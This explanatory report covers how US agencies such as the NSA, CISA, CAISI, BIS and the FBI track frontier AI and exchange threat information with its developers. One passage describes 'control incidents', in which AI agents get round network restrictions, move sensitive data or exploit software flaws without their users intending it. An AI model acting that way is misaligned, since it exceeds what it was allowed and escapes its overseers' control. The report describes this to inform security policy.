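# How national security agencies track frontier AI and share threat information with its developers

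## What does it mean for a security agency to track frontier AI?

For a national security agency, tracking frontier AI means keeping a current estimate of what the most capable AI models of the day can do, what their successors will probably be able to do, and who is trying to steal or misuse them. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models. Their abilities matter to security agencies because a system that finds flaws in software is useful to attackers as well as defenders. In the United States, several agencies share the work of tracking them. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) pursues spies and criminals at home, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to defend civilian networks, and a centre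 inside the Commerce Department tests AI models.

Frontier AI is harder to observe from outside than many of the dangerous technologies agencies have tracked before. Radar can follow a missile test, and a uranium enrichment plant is hard to hide from satellites indefinitely. But a frontier model is a very large file of numbers on a company's servers, and nobody can tell by looking at the data center whether the model can produce a working cyberattack. Even the company learns much of what its model can do only by testing it after training.

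The government did not make these files and has no general right to open them. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may offer agencies early access to certain models, but the order authorises no compulsory licence or permit. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part. Although early access is voluntary, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government can therefore sometimes stop a model that worries it, but this does not give it the power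 to inspect what every company has.

A developer's view is also limited, because it sees an attacker only when the attacker touches something the developer watches, such as a login page or an employee's laptop. It cannot read a foreign spy service's messages or follow its officers abroad. An agency may therefore know for months that a foreign service is interested in a company before anyone at the company notices anything odd. On 8 December 2026 the NSA said that foreign spies were "actively targeting" AI companies' technology and people, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

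### Models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so a model can stop being a frontier model when somebody builds a better one. A developer is a company that trains frontier models. Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A firm that builds a product on another company's model is not a developer in this sense, and would usually know far less about what the model can do.

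Executive Order 14409 uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model", for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

How much an agency can learn about a model depends a good deal on whether the developer has released it. Once a model is on sale, government testers can use it much as any customer can. An unreleased model may still be in training, or it may be finished and already in use by the developer's own staff. Agencies mostly depend on the developer to learn what such a model can do, or even that it exists. This matters because an unreleased model may be stronger than anything on the market, and a thief who copied it would have it before the agencies had tested it.

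An open-weight model is at the other extreme. Its developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it. Testers don't need the developer's cooperation. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model this way on 16 June 2026, and the Commerce Department's testing centre has since assessed it, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Publishing the weights also removes most means of control, because the developer cannot see what people do with their copies, and neither it nor any government can recall them.

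### Information in two directions

Developers can tell the government about a model's capabilities, about attempts by customers or intruders to misuse it, and about incidents. The term "incident" can cover ordinary break-ins as well as problems peculiar to AI. The NSA and its partners describe "control incidents" in guidance for organisations that train and test models. In these incidents, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) take significant actions that their users did not intend. An agent might get round a restriction on network access, move sensitive data to another system, or exploit a software flaw to break into a system. Such incidents need not involve a foreign enemy, and an agency that watched only for spies would miss the ones that don't.

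One example of this flow is a joint statement of 2 December 2026, in which the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. In consultation with the companies, the agencies judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Officials therefore relied partly on the firms whose models had revealed a danger to the nation's communications to assess that danger.

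Governments also share information with developers, mostly about which foreign services are spying on AI companies, what they have stolen or want to steal, and what methods they use. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" Chinese efforts at distillation, as Kelley reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company can use it to copy a rival's capabilities without stealing the weights, by sending the rival's model many questions and training its own model on the answers. Two months earlier a senior White House official had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model, according to Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

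Information held by an agency or a developer is often more useful once the other has seen it. Suppose a developer notices several hundred new accounts asking its model oddly systematic questions. It cannot tell from its own records whether they belong to a university project or a rival's copying operation. An agency that knows the accounts' payment details belong to a front company can resolve the question, but only if the developer has shared those details. The agency also gains a new lead on the people behind the front company.

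Developers still have reasons to hesitate. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies joining the voluntary framework will get closer help with security, but may also face more probing questions about their models' design and training data. It also warns that sensitive model details could attract attackers once they are gathered in federal systems. A company deciding whether to share has to weigh the government's protection against its record of keeping secrets, which the company may not be able to judge well.

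### Classification and clearances

Much of what agencies know about attackers is classified, so the law restricts who may see it. The United States classifies information as Confidential if disclosing it could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. To read classified material, a person needs a security clearance, which the government grants after checking their background, finances and foreign contacts. They must also have a "need to know", meaning that their work requires that particular information. Intercepted communications often carry further restrictions, and people may read such material only in specially protected rooms.

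The fact in a secret report is often less sensitive than how the agency learned it. Suppose the NSA intercepts a foreign intelligence service's messages and learns that the service has recruited an engineer at an AI company. If the company fires the engineer the next morning, the service may conclude that somebody is reading its messages and change its codes. The NSA could brief one executive who has a security clearance and ask them to delay acting. It could also remove every hint of the source and share a vaguer warning that is unclassified or classified at a lower level. That warning can reach more of the people who could act on it, but it contains less detail for them to act on. Public warnings, such as the one about distillation, go furthest in this direction because every developer can read them, as can the attackers.

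Some of the testing is secret too. Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, with agencies sharing the results with developers "as appropriate". Secrecy makes sense here because a published test would show adversaries which abilities worry the NSA most, and developers could train models on the questions. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests are any good. Even documents about the testing framework are hard to obtain. The administration refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

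Developers also have secrets, such as their training methods, but these are trade secrets. Contracts and commercial law protect them, and no clearance system governs who inside the company may see them. Executive Order 14409 therefore makes government access subject to confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual-property requirements, and to measures against untrustworthy insiders.

### Collecting intelligence and testing models

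Intelligence collection and technical testing both produce knowledge about AI and are easily confused, especially at the NSA, which does some of each. Collection means gathering information that others want to keep hidden, for instance by intercepting messages or recruiting informants. It can reveal that a foreign government plans to steal a model, or how advanced a foreign laboratory's work is. The information tends to be fragmentary, and the target may be lying.

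In testing, evaluators give a model a set of tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and record how often it succeeds. They need the model itself or at least a connection to it, so testing an unreleased model requires the developer's consent. A good result is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but a poor one is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because the testers may have failed to draw out its best performance. Evaluators also can't learn from these tests who is trying to steal the model.

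American law keeps the two activities apart for American developers. Surveillance rules treat a company incorporated in the United States much as they treat a citizen, so the NSA may not simply target OpenAI's internal messages as it might those of a laboratory in Beijing. Agencies can therefore have better means of spying on a foreign developer than on a domestic one. To track domestic developers, they rely largely on testing and on what the companies choose or are required to report.

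### From 2023 to December 2026

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models before and after release. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. That June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Carvao (2025) saw as a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 and, three days later, a memorandum on AI in national security work. According to DiMolfetta's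 *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the memorandum told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. In September the NSA began to reorganise itself around five "mission centers", one of them for AI (Matishak, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, 2026). On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to stop saying "artificial intelligence", and the joint statement on encryption followed on 2 December.

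### Why the US government now says "super intelligence"

The September order, number 14434, replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in the executive branch's letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump had suggested the name at the United Nations about a week earlier and then put it to a vote on social media, where it beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

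Under the order, SI means whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term unless amended. The order also starts work on a new legal definition, which Congress would have to enact.

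AI developers usually write the word as "superintelligence" and typically use it differently, to mean a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, as Giella explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The two senses are easy to confuse in the names of offices. NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center has the job of promoting the secure development and use of AI in national security systems and the defence industry, which is roughly the job it had when it was called the AI Security Center.

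| What it is | Earlier name | Newer official name | When it changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The technology | Artificial intelligence (AI) | Super Intelligence (SI) | 29 September 2026 |
| Commerce Department's testing centre | AI Safety Institute, then Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | June 2025, then autumn 2026 |
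| NSA's centre for AI security | AI Security Center | Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC) | Autumn 2026 |
| Pentagon's AI office | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) | Super Intelligence Office (SIO) | November 2026 |
| The Pentagon's department | Department of Defense | Department of War, as a secondary name | September 2025 |

The Pentagon announced the renaming of its CDAO on 13 November and said that existing programmes would continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office also redesigned its website, and experts have since urged it to tell the public more about itself, as its predecessor did, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

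Both old and new names are now in use. NIST credits the GLM-5.2 assessment to "CAISI" on a page that bears the name CAISSI. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", and Giella quotes Congressman Ted Lieu, who expects Congress to do the same. Documents written before the change still use the old names. For example, the June 2026 memorandum assigns work to the NSA's "AI Security Center", which has since been renamed.

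## Which US agencies watch frontier AI, and what is each one's job?

At least eight US agencies share the job of watching frontier AI, and most of them added it to an older mission such as codebreaking, export licensing or protecting banks. Two presidential documents from June 2026 set out most of their current duties. Executive Order 14409 covers cyber defence and testing models for cyber capabilities. In the memorandum that followed, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to help protect the companies that make it.

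### The National Security Agency

The NSA, part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects national security systems, the networks that carry classified information or that soldiers and spies depend on. In its protective work, it focuses particularly on the defence industrial base, the companies that supply the armed forces. The NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, also commands US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace.

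The NSA probably has the widest view of frontier AI of any US agency. It can learn from intercepts what foreign laboratories are building and which American companies foreign spies are targeting. Its director also needs access to American models to decide which are covered frontier models. The agency uses frontier AI itself, too. DiMolfetta cites reporting that NSA staff have tested Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, on the defences of US military networks, and have studied how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA's view is most limited inside the United States, where surveillance law restricts it.

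The NSA's AI unit is the Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC). The NSA defines the unit's field as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". SISC is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which The Record describes as an unclassified hub where government and company experts exchange information about hacking. This location is practical because many engineers at AI companies have no security clearance. Under NSPM-11, the NSA uses SISC to build partnerships with willing companies. The partners may exchange threat intelligence, vet employees, improve data center security and hold joint red-team exercises, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The memorandum compares some of this help to the technical support that defense suppliers already get.

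SISC's place in the agency may change, because the five new mission centers are to replace the NSA's existing directorates. The centers will cover AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. Rudd told staff about the plan in early September 2026 and gave them 30 days to start carrying it out. Matishak reports that each center will have its own chief and that a former official expects all five to be fully working by January 2027. The main aim is to get intelligence to the battlefield faster, so the AI center may spend more time using AI than watching the companies that build it. It was also unclear in September what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, and therefore to SISC.

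Officials told Matishak that Rudd and the deputy director knew such a quick change would "break things". The NSA's last reorganisation on this scale, about a decade ago, still angers current and former officials, who say it made the bureaucracy more confusing. Paul Nakasone, who ran the agency from 2018 to 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's board, is more hopeful. He says the change is a good thing but that its success depends on "how you implement the change" (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*).

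### The Commerce Department

Commerce has two relevant bodies with very different jobs. The first is CAISI, the testing centre inside the standards agency NIST. NIST calls it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. Commerce gave the centre its present form in 2025. Its duties, as listed then by SSTI, an organisation that follows science policy, include writing guidelines, helping industry develop voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI can examine American models through those agreements, and it also assesses foreign ones. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 survey of the agencies, says CAISI's mandate covers biology as well as cyber capabilities.

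CAISI cannot force a developer to cooperate, and in 2026 it lost some of its independence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A month later ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISI draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from an AI system's help.

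The second body, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), runs export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its AI work has mostly concerned chips and the machines that make them. When a company applies for a licence to sell advanced chips abroad, BIS learns who wants them and how many, so it can roughly estimate how much computing power a foreign developer could gather. Smuggled chips don't appear in licence applications, though, and BIS can infer little from the number of chips about how good the resulting model is.

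Neither of the June documents gives BIS a task. But within weeks of their publication, Commerce, with BIS's support, used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. Horizon notes that if Commerce does this regularly, the bureau's responsibilities could expand from hardware to include models. BIS would then have to judge what a model can do, which requires different skills from tracking shipments.

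### The Department of Homeland Security

The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends most of the civilian federal government's networks. It also coordinates security advice for 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals. It can order civilian agencies to fix flaws in their systems, but it mostly offers private companies advice and help. Two of its units deal with AI. A unit within the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative works with leading AI companies on cyber defence, and the National Risk Management Center studies the risks AI poses to infrastructure.

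CISA works on defense, so if criminals use a new model to break into dozens of small water utilities, it may hear about it before any agency that tests models does. Executive Order 14409 has CISA lead the classified tests of cyber capabilities jointly with Treasury and the NSA, and asks it to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Horizon reported in June that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead the agency.

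The department also has an Office of Intelligence and Analysis, whose job is to share intelligence with states, cities and private companies, and to bring what they know back to the federal government. It looks like a natural channel for warning an AI company that has no defence contracts, but neither June document names it. NSPM-11 covers it only as part of the intelligence community.

### The Director of National Intelligence

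Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had shown how badly the intelligence agencies shared information. The director heads the intelligence community and is the president's principal adviser on intelligence, as ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* explains. Clayton, who took over in 2026, had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and then served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan.

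NSPM-11 makes the director responsible for prioritizing the collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign AI, including chips, data centers, models, applications and foreign governments' AI policies. The director's office does not intercept messages or run informants, so it sets priorities for the agencies that do, mainly the NSA and the CIA, and combines what they find. Under the memorandum, the State Department is also supposed to work out, in consultation with the director, how to share the findings with allies. The memorandum does not make the director responsible for estimating what American models can do.

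Some in Congress seem to have thought even the monitoring of foreign AI needed more attention. An amendment on the House Rules Committee (2026) website proposed a Pentagon cell to monitor how close China and other adversaries are to artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The cell would have worked with the NSA, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. This proposal, too, left out American developers.

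### The Energy Department and its nuclear security agency

The Energy Department oversees 17 national laboratories. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear weapons and oversees three of the laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. These three have staff who can tell whether a model's detailed advice on building a nuclear device would work, and rooms where they are allowed to discuss it. A tester without access to weapons secrets may have no way of knowing, and the developer can't ask publicly. According to Horizon, the department's supercomputers were the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

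Executive Order 14409 gives the Department of Energy no task. Under NSPM-11, the department helps protect willing developers, takes part in planning secure computing facilities, and applies AI to national security work through its Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science. The planned facilities include a "test range" for national security uses of AI. The published text does not tell the department to test frontier models for nuclear, chemical or biological dangers. In 2025, when CAISI's future was in doubt, Kratsios suggested that the department could take on some of that testing. Horizon thinks the national laboratories could plausibly do the work if CAISI shrinks.

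### Treasury and the FBI

Treasury's traditional job is to keep the financial system safe, and it had little to do with AI policy before 2026. That changed when Anthropic announced Mythos, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the same day. Executive Order 14409 then made Treasury a joint leader of the classified cyber tests and put it in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws. Its Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection already exchanges threat information with banks, so Treasury can learn quickly when attackers try to steal money. Its newer AI office mostly oversees the department's own use of AI.

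The FBI is the lead agency for investigating cyber intrusions, and it also investigates foreign spying inside the United States. With a court's approval, it can search servers and accounts that the NSA may not access. That makes it the agency most likely to identify an insider who steals from a developer, although it usually needs a tip or some sign of a crime before it can start. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General, who oversees the FBI, to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to the FBI's director, among other officials, but its published text gives the FBI no separate AI task.

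### How the duties moved between 2024 and 2026

The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as NSM-25, named Commerce's AI Safety Institute, a civilian testing centre, as the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing before and after release. Specialist agencies were to do the secret testing, with the NSA building classified tests of cyber capabilities and the Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA, testing for nuclear and radiological risks.

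Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept much of this design. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 describes the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, AI infrastructure and international diplomacy, but the plan also assigned security work to several agencies. CAISI, the renamed institute, would study Chinese models and lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies with expertise in cyberattacks and weapons. Homeland Security would set up an AI-ISAC where organisations could exchange warnings. The intelligence agencies would work with Energy, CAISI and the White House to collect information on foreign frontier projects.

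The documents of June 2026 broke with that pattern. Executive Order 14409 put Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly in charge of the classified cyber tests and of the arrangements for early access to models. They only have to consult Commerce, acting through NIST. NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's NSM-25 and is not addressed to the secretaries of commerce or of health and human services, both of whom NSM-25 had addressed. According to the fact sheet, NSM-25 was replaced because it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the military too dependent on single suppliers. Neither complaint explains why the civilian testing centre should lose its lead role.

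One likely reason is Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. By the spring of 2026 this was the urgent problem, and the NSA knows more about it than NIST does. Horizon similarly attributes the current set of leading agencies to the effect of frontier models on cybersecurity, and expects the set to change if the next surprise comes from biology.

### The Super Intelligence Force

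On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force to coordinate this work, the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton leads it, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) instead lists two leaders, Clayton and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The other members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael, the government's personnel director Scott Kupor and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. The force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

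Trump said it would coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI, and would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI companies. It has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The announcement came a few days after AI executives visited the White House and, according to Trump, signed a voluntary accord under which they would largely police themselves.

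The appointment gives Clayton an unusual pair of jobs. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, notes that the intelligence director will now lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. One person can now see secret reports on foreign AI and also hear from American developers, which might help combine the two kinds of information. But it also involves the head of the spy agencies in domestic regulation, which may make some developers less frank.

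| Agency and AI unit | Main duties concerning frontier AI | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSA (SISC and a new AI mission center) | Decides which models are covered frontier models; intercepts foreign communications; helps protect developers | Cannot freely collect on American companies |
| Commerce: CAISI | Tests models under voluntary agreements; acts as industry's main contact | Small, with no power to compel developers |
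| Commerce: BIS | Controls exports of chips and, in one case so far, access to a model | Sees hardware better than capabilities |
| Homeland Security: CISA | Defends civilian networks; jointly leads the cyber tests | Lost about a third of its staff in a year |
| Homeland Security: Office of Intelligence and Analysis | Passes intelligence to states, cities and companies | Has no AI task of its own in the June documents |
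| Director of National Intelligence | Sets priorities for intelligence on foreign AI; leads the Super Intelligence Force | Relies on other agencies to collect |
| Energy Department and NNSA | Supplies weapons expertise and secure computing; helps protect developers | Has no published order to test frontier models |
| Treasury | Jointly leads the cyber tests; runs the clearinghouse | New to AI policy |
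| FBI | Investigates intrusions and spying at home | Usually needs a tip or signs of a crime |

### Where duties overlap and where they leave gaps

More agencies share the job of talking to developers than any other. CAISI is officially the main contact, but Treasury, the NSA and CISA run the early-access arrangements, and under NSPM-11 the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence director and the NSA must form partnerships with the same few companies. In the memorandum, Trump asks agencies to coordinate these approaches only "when practicable". Reuters reports that a White House official mentioned coordination problems when speaking to The Information about the CAISI moves.

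A company with something urgent to report may go to whichever official it trusts. Amazon took its concerns about safety issues at Anthropic to Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). This informal route can be fast, but it works best for companies that already know a cabinet secretary, and the people who test models may hear the news late or not at all.

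Agencies can also get in each other's way. DiMolfetta reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 in June, during the export-control dispute between the administration and Anthropic. The NSA had been using the model for national defence when the government restricted it to keep it out of the wrong hands. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

The gaps in coverage are less visible than the overlaps but probably matter more. The largest is in biology and chemistry, which the covered-model threshold leaves out. CAISI still has a mandate to test for biological risks, but its role has shrunk more than any other agency's. The Energy Department has relevant experts, but no published order directs it to use them on these risks. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex, which may assign some of this work.

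In August the White House told developers that the early-access programme would not include open-weight models, which leaves another gap. CAISI has examined Chinese open-weight models, but only once they were public. Neither June document requires any agency to combine what the government knows about American models with what it knows about foreign ones. To know how far ahead American developers are, a president would need test results from CAISI and the NSA, chip data from BIS and intelligence from Clayton's agencies. Clayton's task force could bring these together, but its only announced deadline is for a single report.

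All of these agencies also need people who understand both AI and security, and such people can earn far more at the companies they would be watching. According to figures cited by Nakasone, half of the government's national security workforce is over 50, only 10% is under 30 and 13.5% could retire immediately. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the drafting of Executive Order 14409, has a few dozen staff, and Horizon reported that some of those working on AI had recently left. Horizon runs a fellowship that places AI experts in government, so it has an interest in the issue, but the losses at CISA and the vacancy at the head of CAISI also suggest a staffing problem. The NSA's cybersecurity directorate went about a year without a permanent chief before David Imbordino took over.

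## What can agencies learn without a developer's help?

Without a developer's help, an agency can still get a fair idea of how good the developer's released models are and how much computing power the developer has. Most of the evidence is public, and private researchers collect much of it. The evidence is weakest for models that nobody outside the company has used.

### Benchmarks and indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems. Developers publish their models' scores, and outside groups run many of the tests themselves. Eventually the best models get almost everything right on a benchmark, and its scores no longer distinguish them. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, as its *Overview* explains.

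Epoch took the method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should therefore score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how fast the score rises with capability. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

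Epoch estimates all these values together, so it can score a model that was run on only some of the tests. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the scale, and gives every other model a score with a range of uncertainty.

In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Since then the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, Epoch AI found, compared with 6 points a year for models without this feature. The same data show how far Chinese developers have trailed American ones:

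| End of month | Highest American score | Highest Chinese score | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 3.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 146.1 | 7.0 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | 10.7 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 |

Most of these scores could be off by two or three points in either direction, so the narrowing in mid-2026 may be partly noise.

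On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Extending the trend of 14 points a year from Fable 5's score in June would give about 168 for November, so Fable 5.2 reached its score roughly five months early. A jump like this should interest an agency because it could mean AI has begun to speed up AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, suggests using the method to detect such accelerations. Bogaart and colleagues point out, however, that this is only one score.

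There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, because the size of each step depends on the statistician's assumptions. Going from 150 to 160 may not be the same improvement as going from 160 to 170. The essay also argues that the 2024 acceleration could be an artefact of measurement, since the choice of benchmarks depends partly on what current models can do. Some benchmarks are also bad. Epoch reviewed eight, verified one, graded three as flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

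A single number also hides differences that matter to a security agency. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score when it came out, but it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). An agency worried about hacking would probably care more about the software engineering scores. High scores also don't guarantee that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave the two models at the top of the index real tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard for an employee.

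### Data centers, power and chips

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, which give off a lot of heat. The cooling equipment is large and mostly outdoors, which Epoch AI says is a key reason big data centers are hard to hide.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, published in November 2026, uses satellite images to work out which buildings were running at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The images go back to October 2023, when crews began to clear the land. Epoch's analysts could tell that Building 1 was running by June 2025 because the fans on some of its cooling towers had left coloured smears in the picture. (Many satellite cameras record each colour a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning blade appears in several places.) In March 2026 they saw water vapour above Building 1 but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it, so they did not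 yet count Building 4 as running. By August they judged that three buildings were running.

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the cooling equipment to help estimate that the data center's computers could draw 170 megawatts. To convert power into computing capacity, they assumed that the chips were Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, and made a further assumption about how efficient those chips were. They also assumed that about 76% of the racks were in use, a figure reported for the whole district. They estimated a capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

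Anyone can count the cooling towers, but estimates of the chips are educated guesses. Still, Colossus 2 is estimated to be about 14 times larger, and only a very large error could account for the whole difference. Estimates for a whole country are much less reliable. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published figures for China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. It counts more than 1,000 facilities with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 for the United States at the end of 2026, and much of that capacity has nothing to do with frontier AI.

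A picture of a building also doesn't show what the computers inside are doing. DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Huawei chips in another Inner Mongolian data center. People familiar with the plan said the chips were for inference, which means running finished models for users, and that DeepSeek had no current plans to train on them, according to TechNode (2026). Without those sources, the number of chips would suggest that DeepSeek was preparing to train a huge model.

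### Export licences and trade records

BIS, the export-control bureau, can see from licence applications who wants advanced chips. Until recently, a Chinese developer could avoid appearing in BIS's records by renting Nvidia chips in a data center outside China, because nobody had to ship anything to China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

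The rule is mainly meant to restrict such deals, but BIS should also learn through it of some that it would otherwise have missed. A Chinese developer that rents through a front company might still escape notice if the data center's owner doesn't look closely at its customers.

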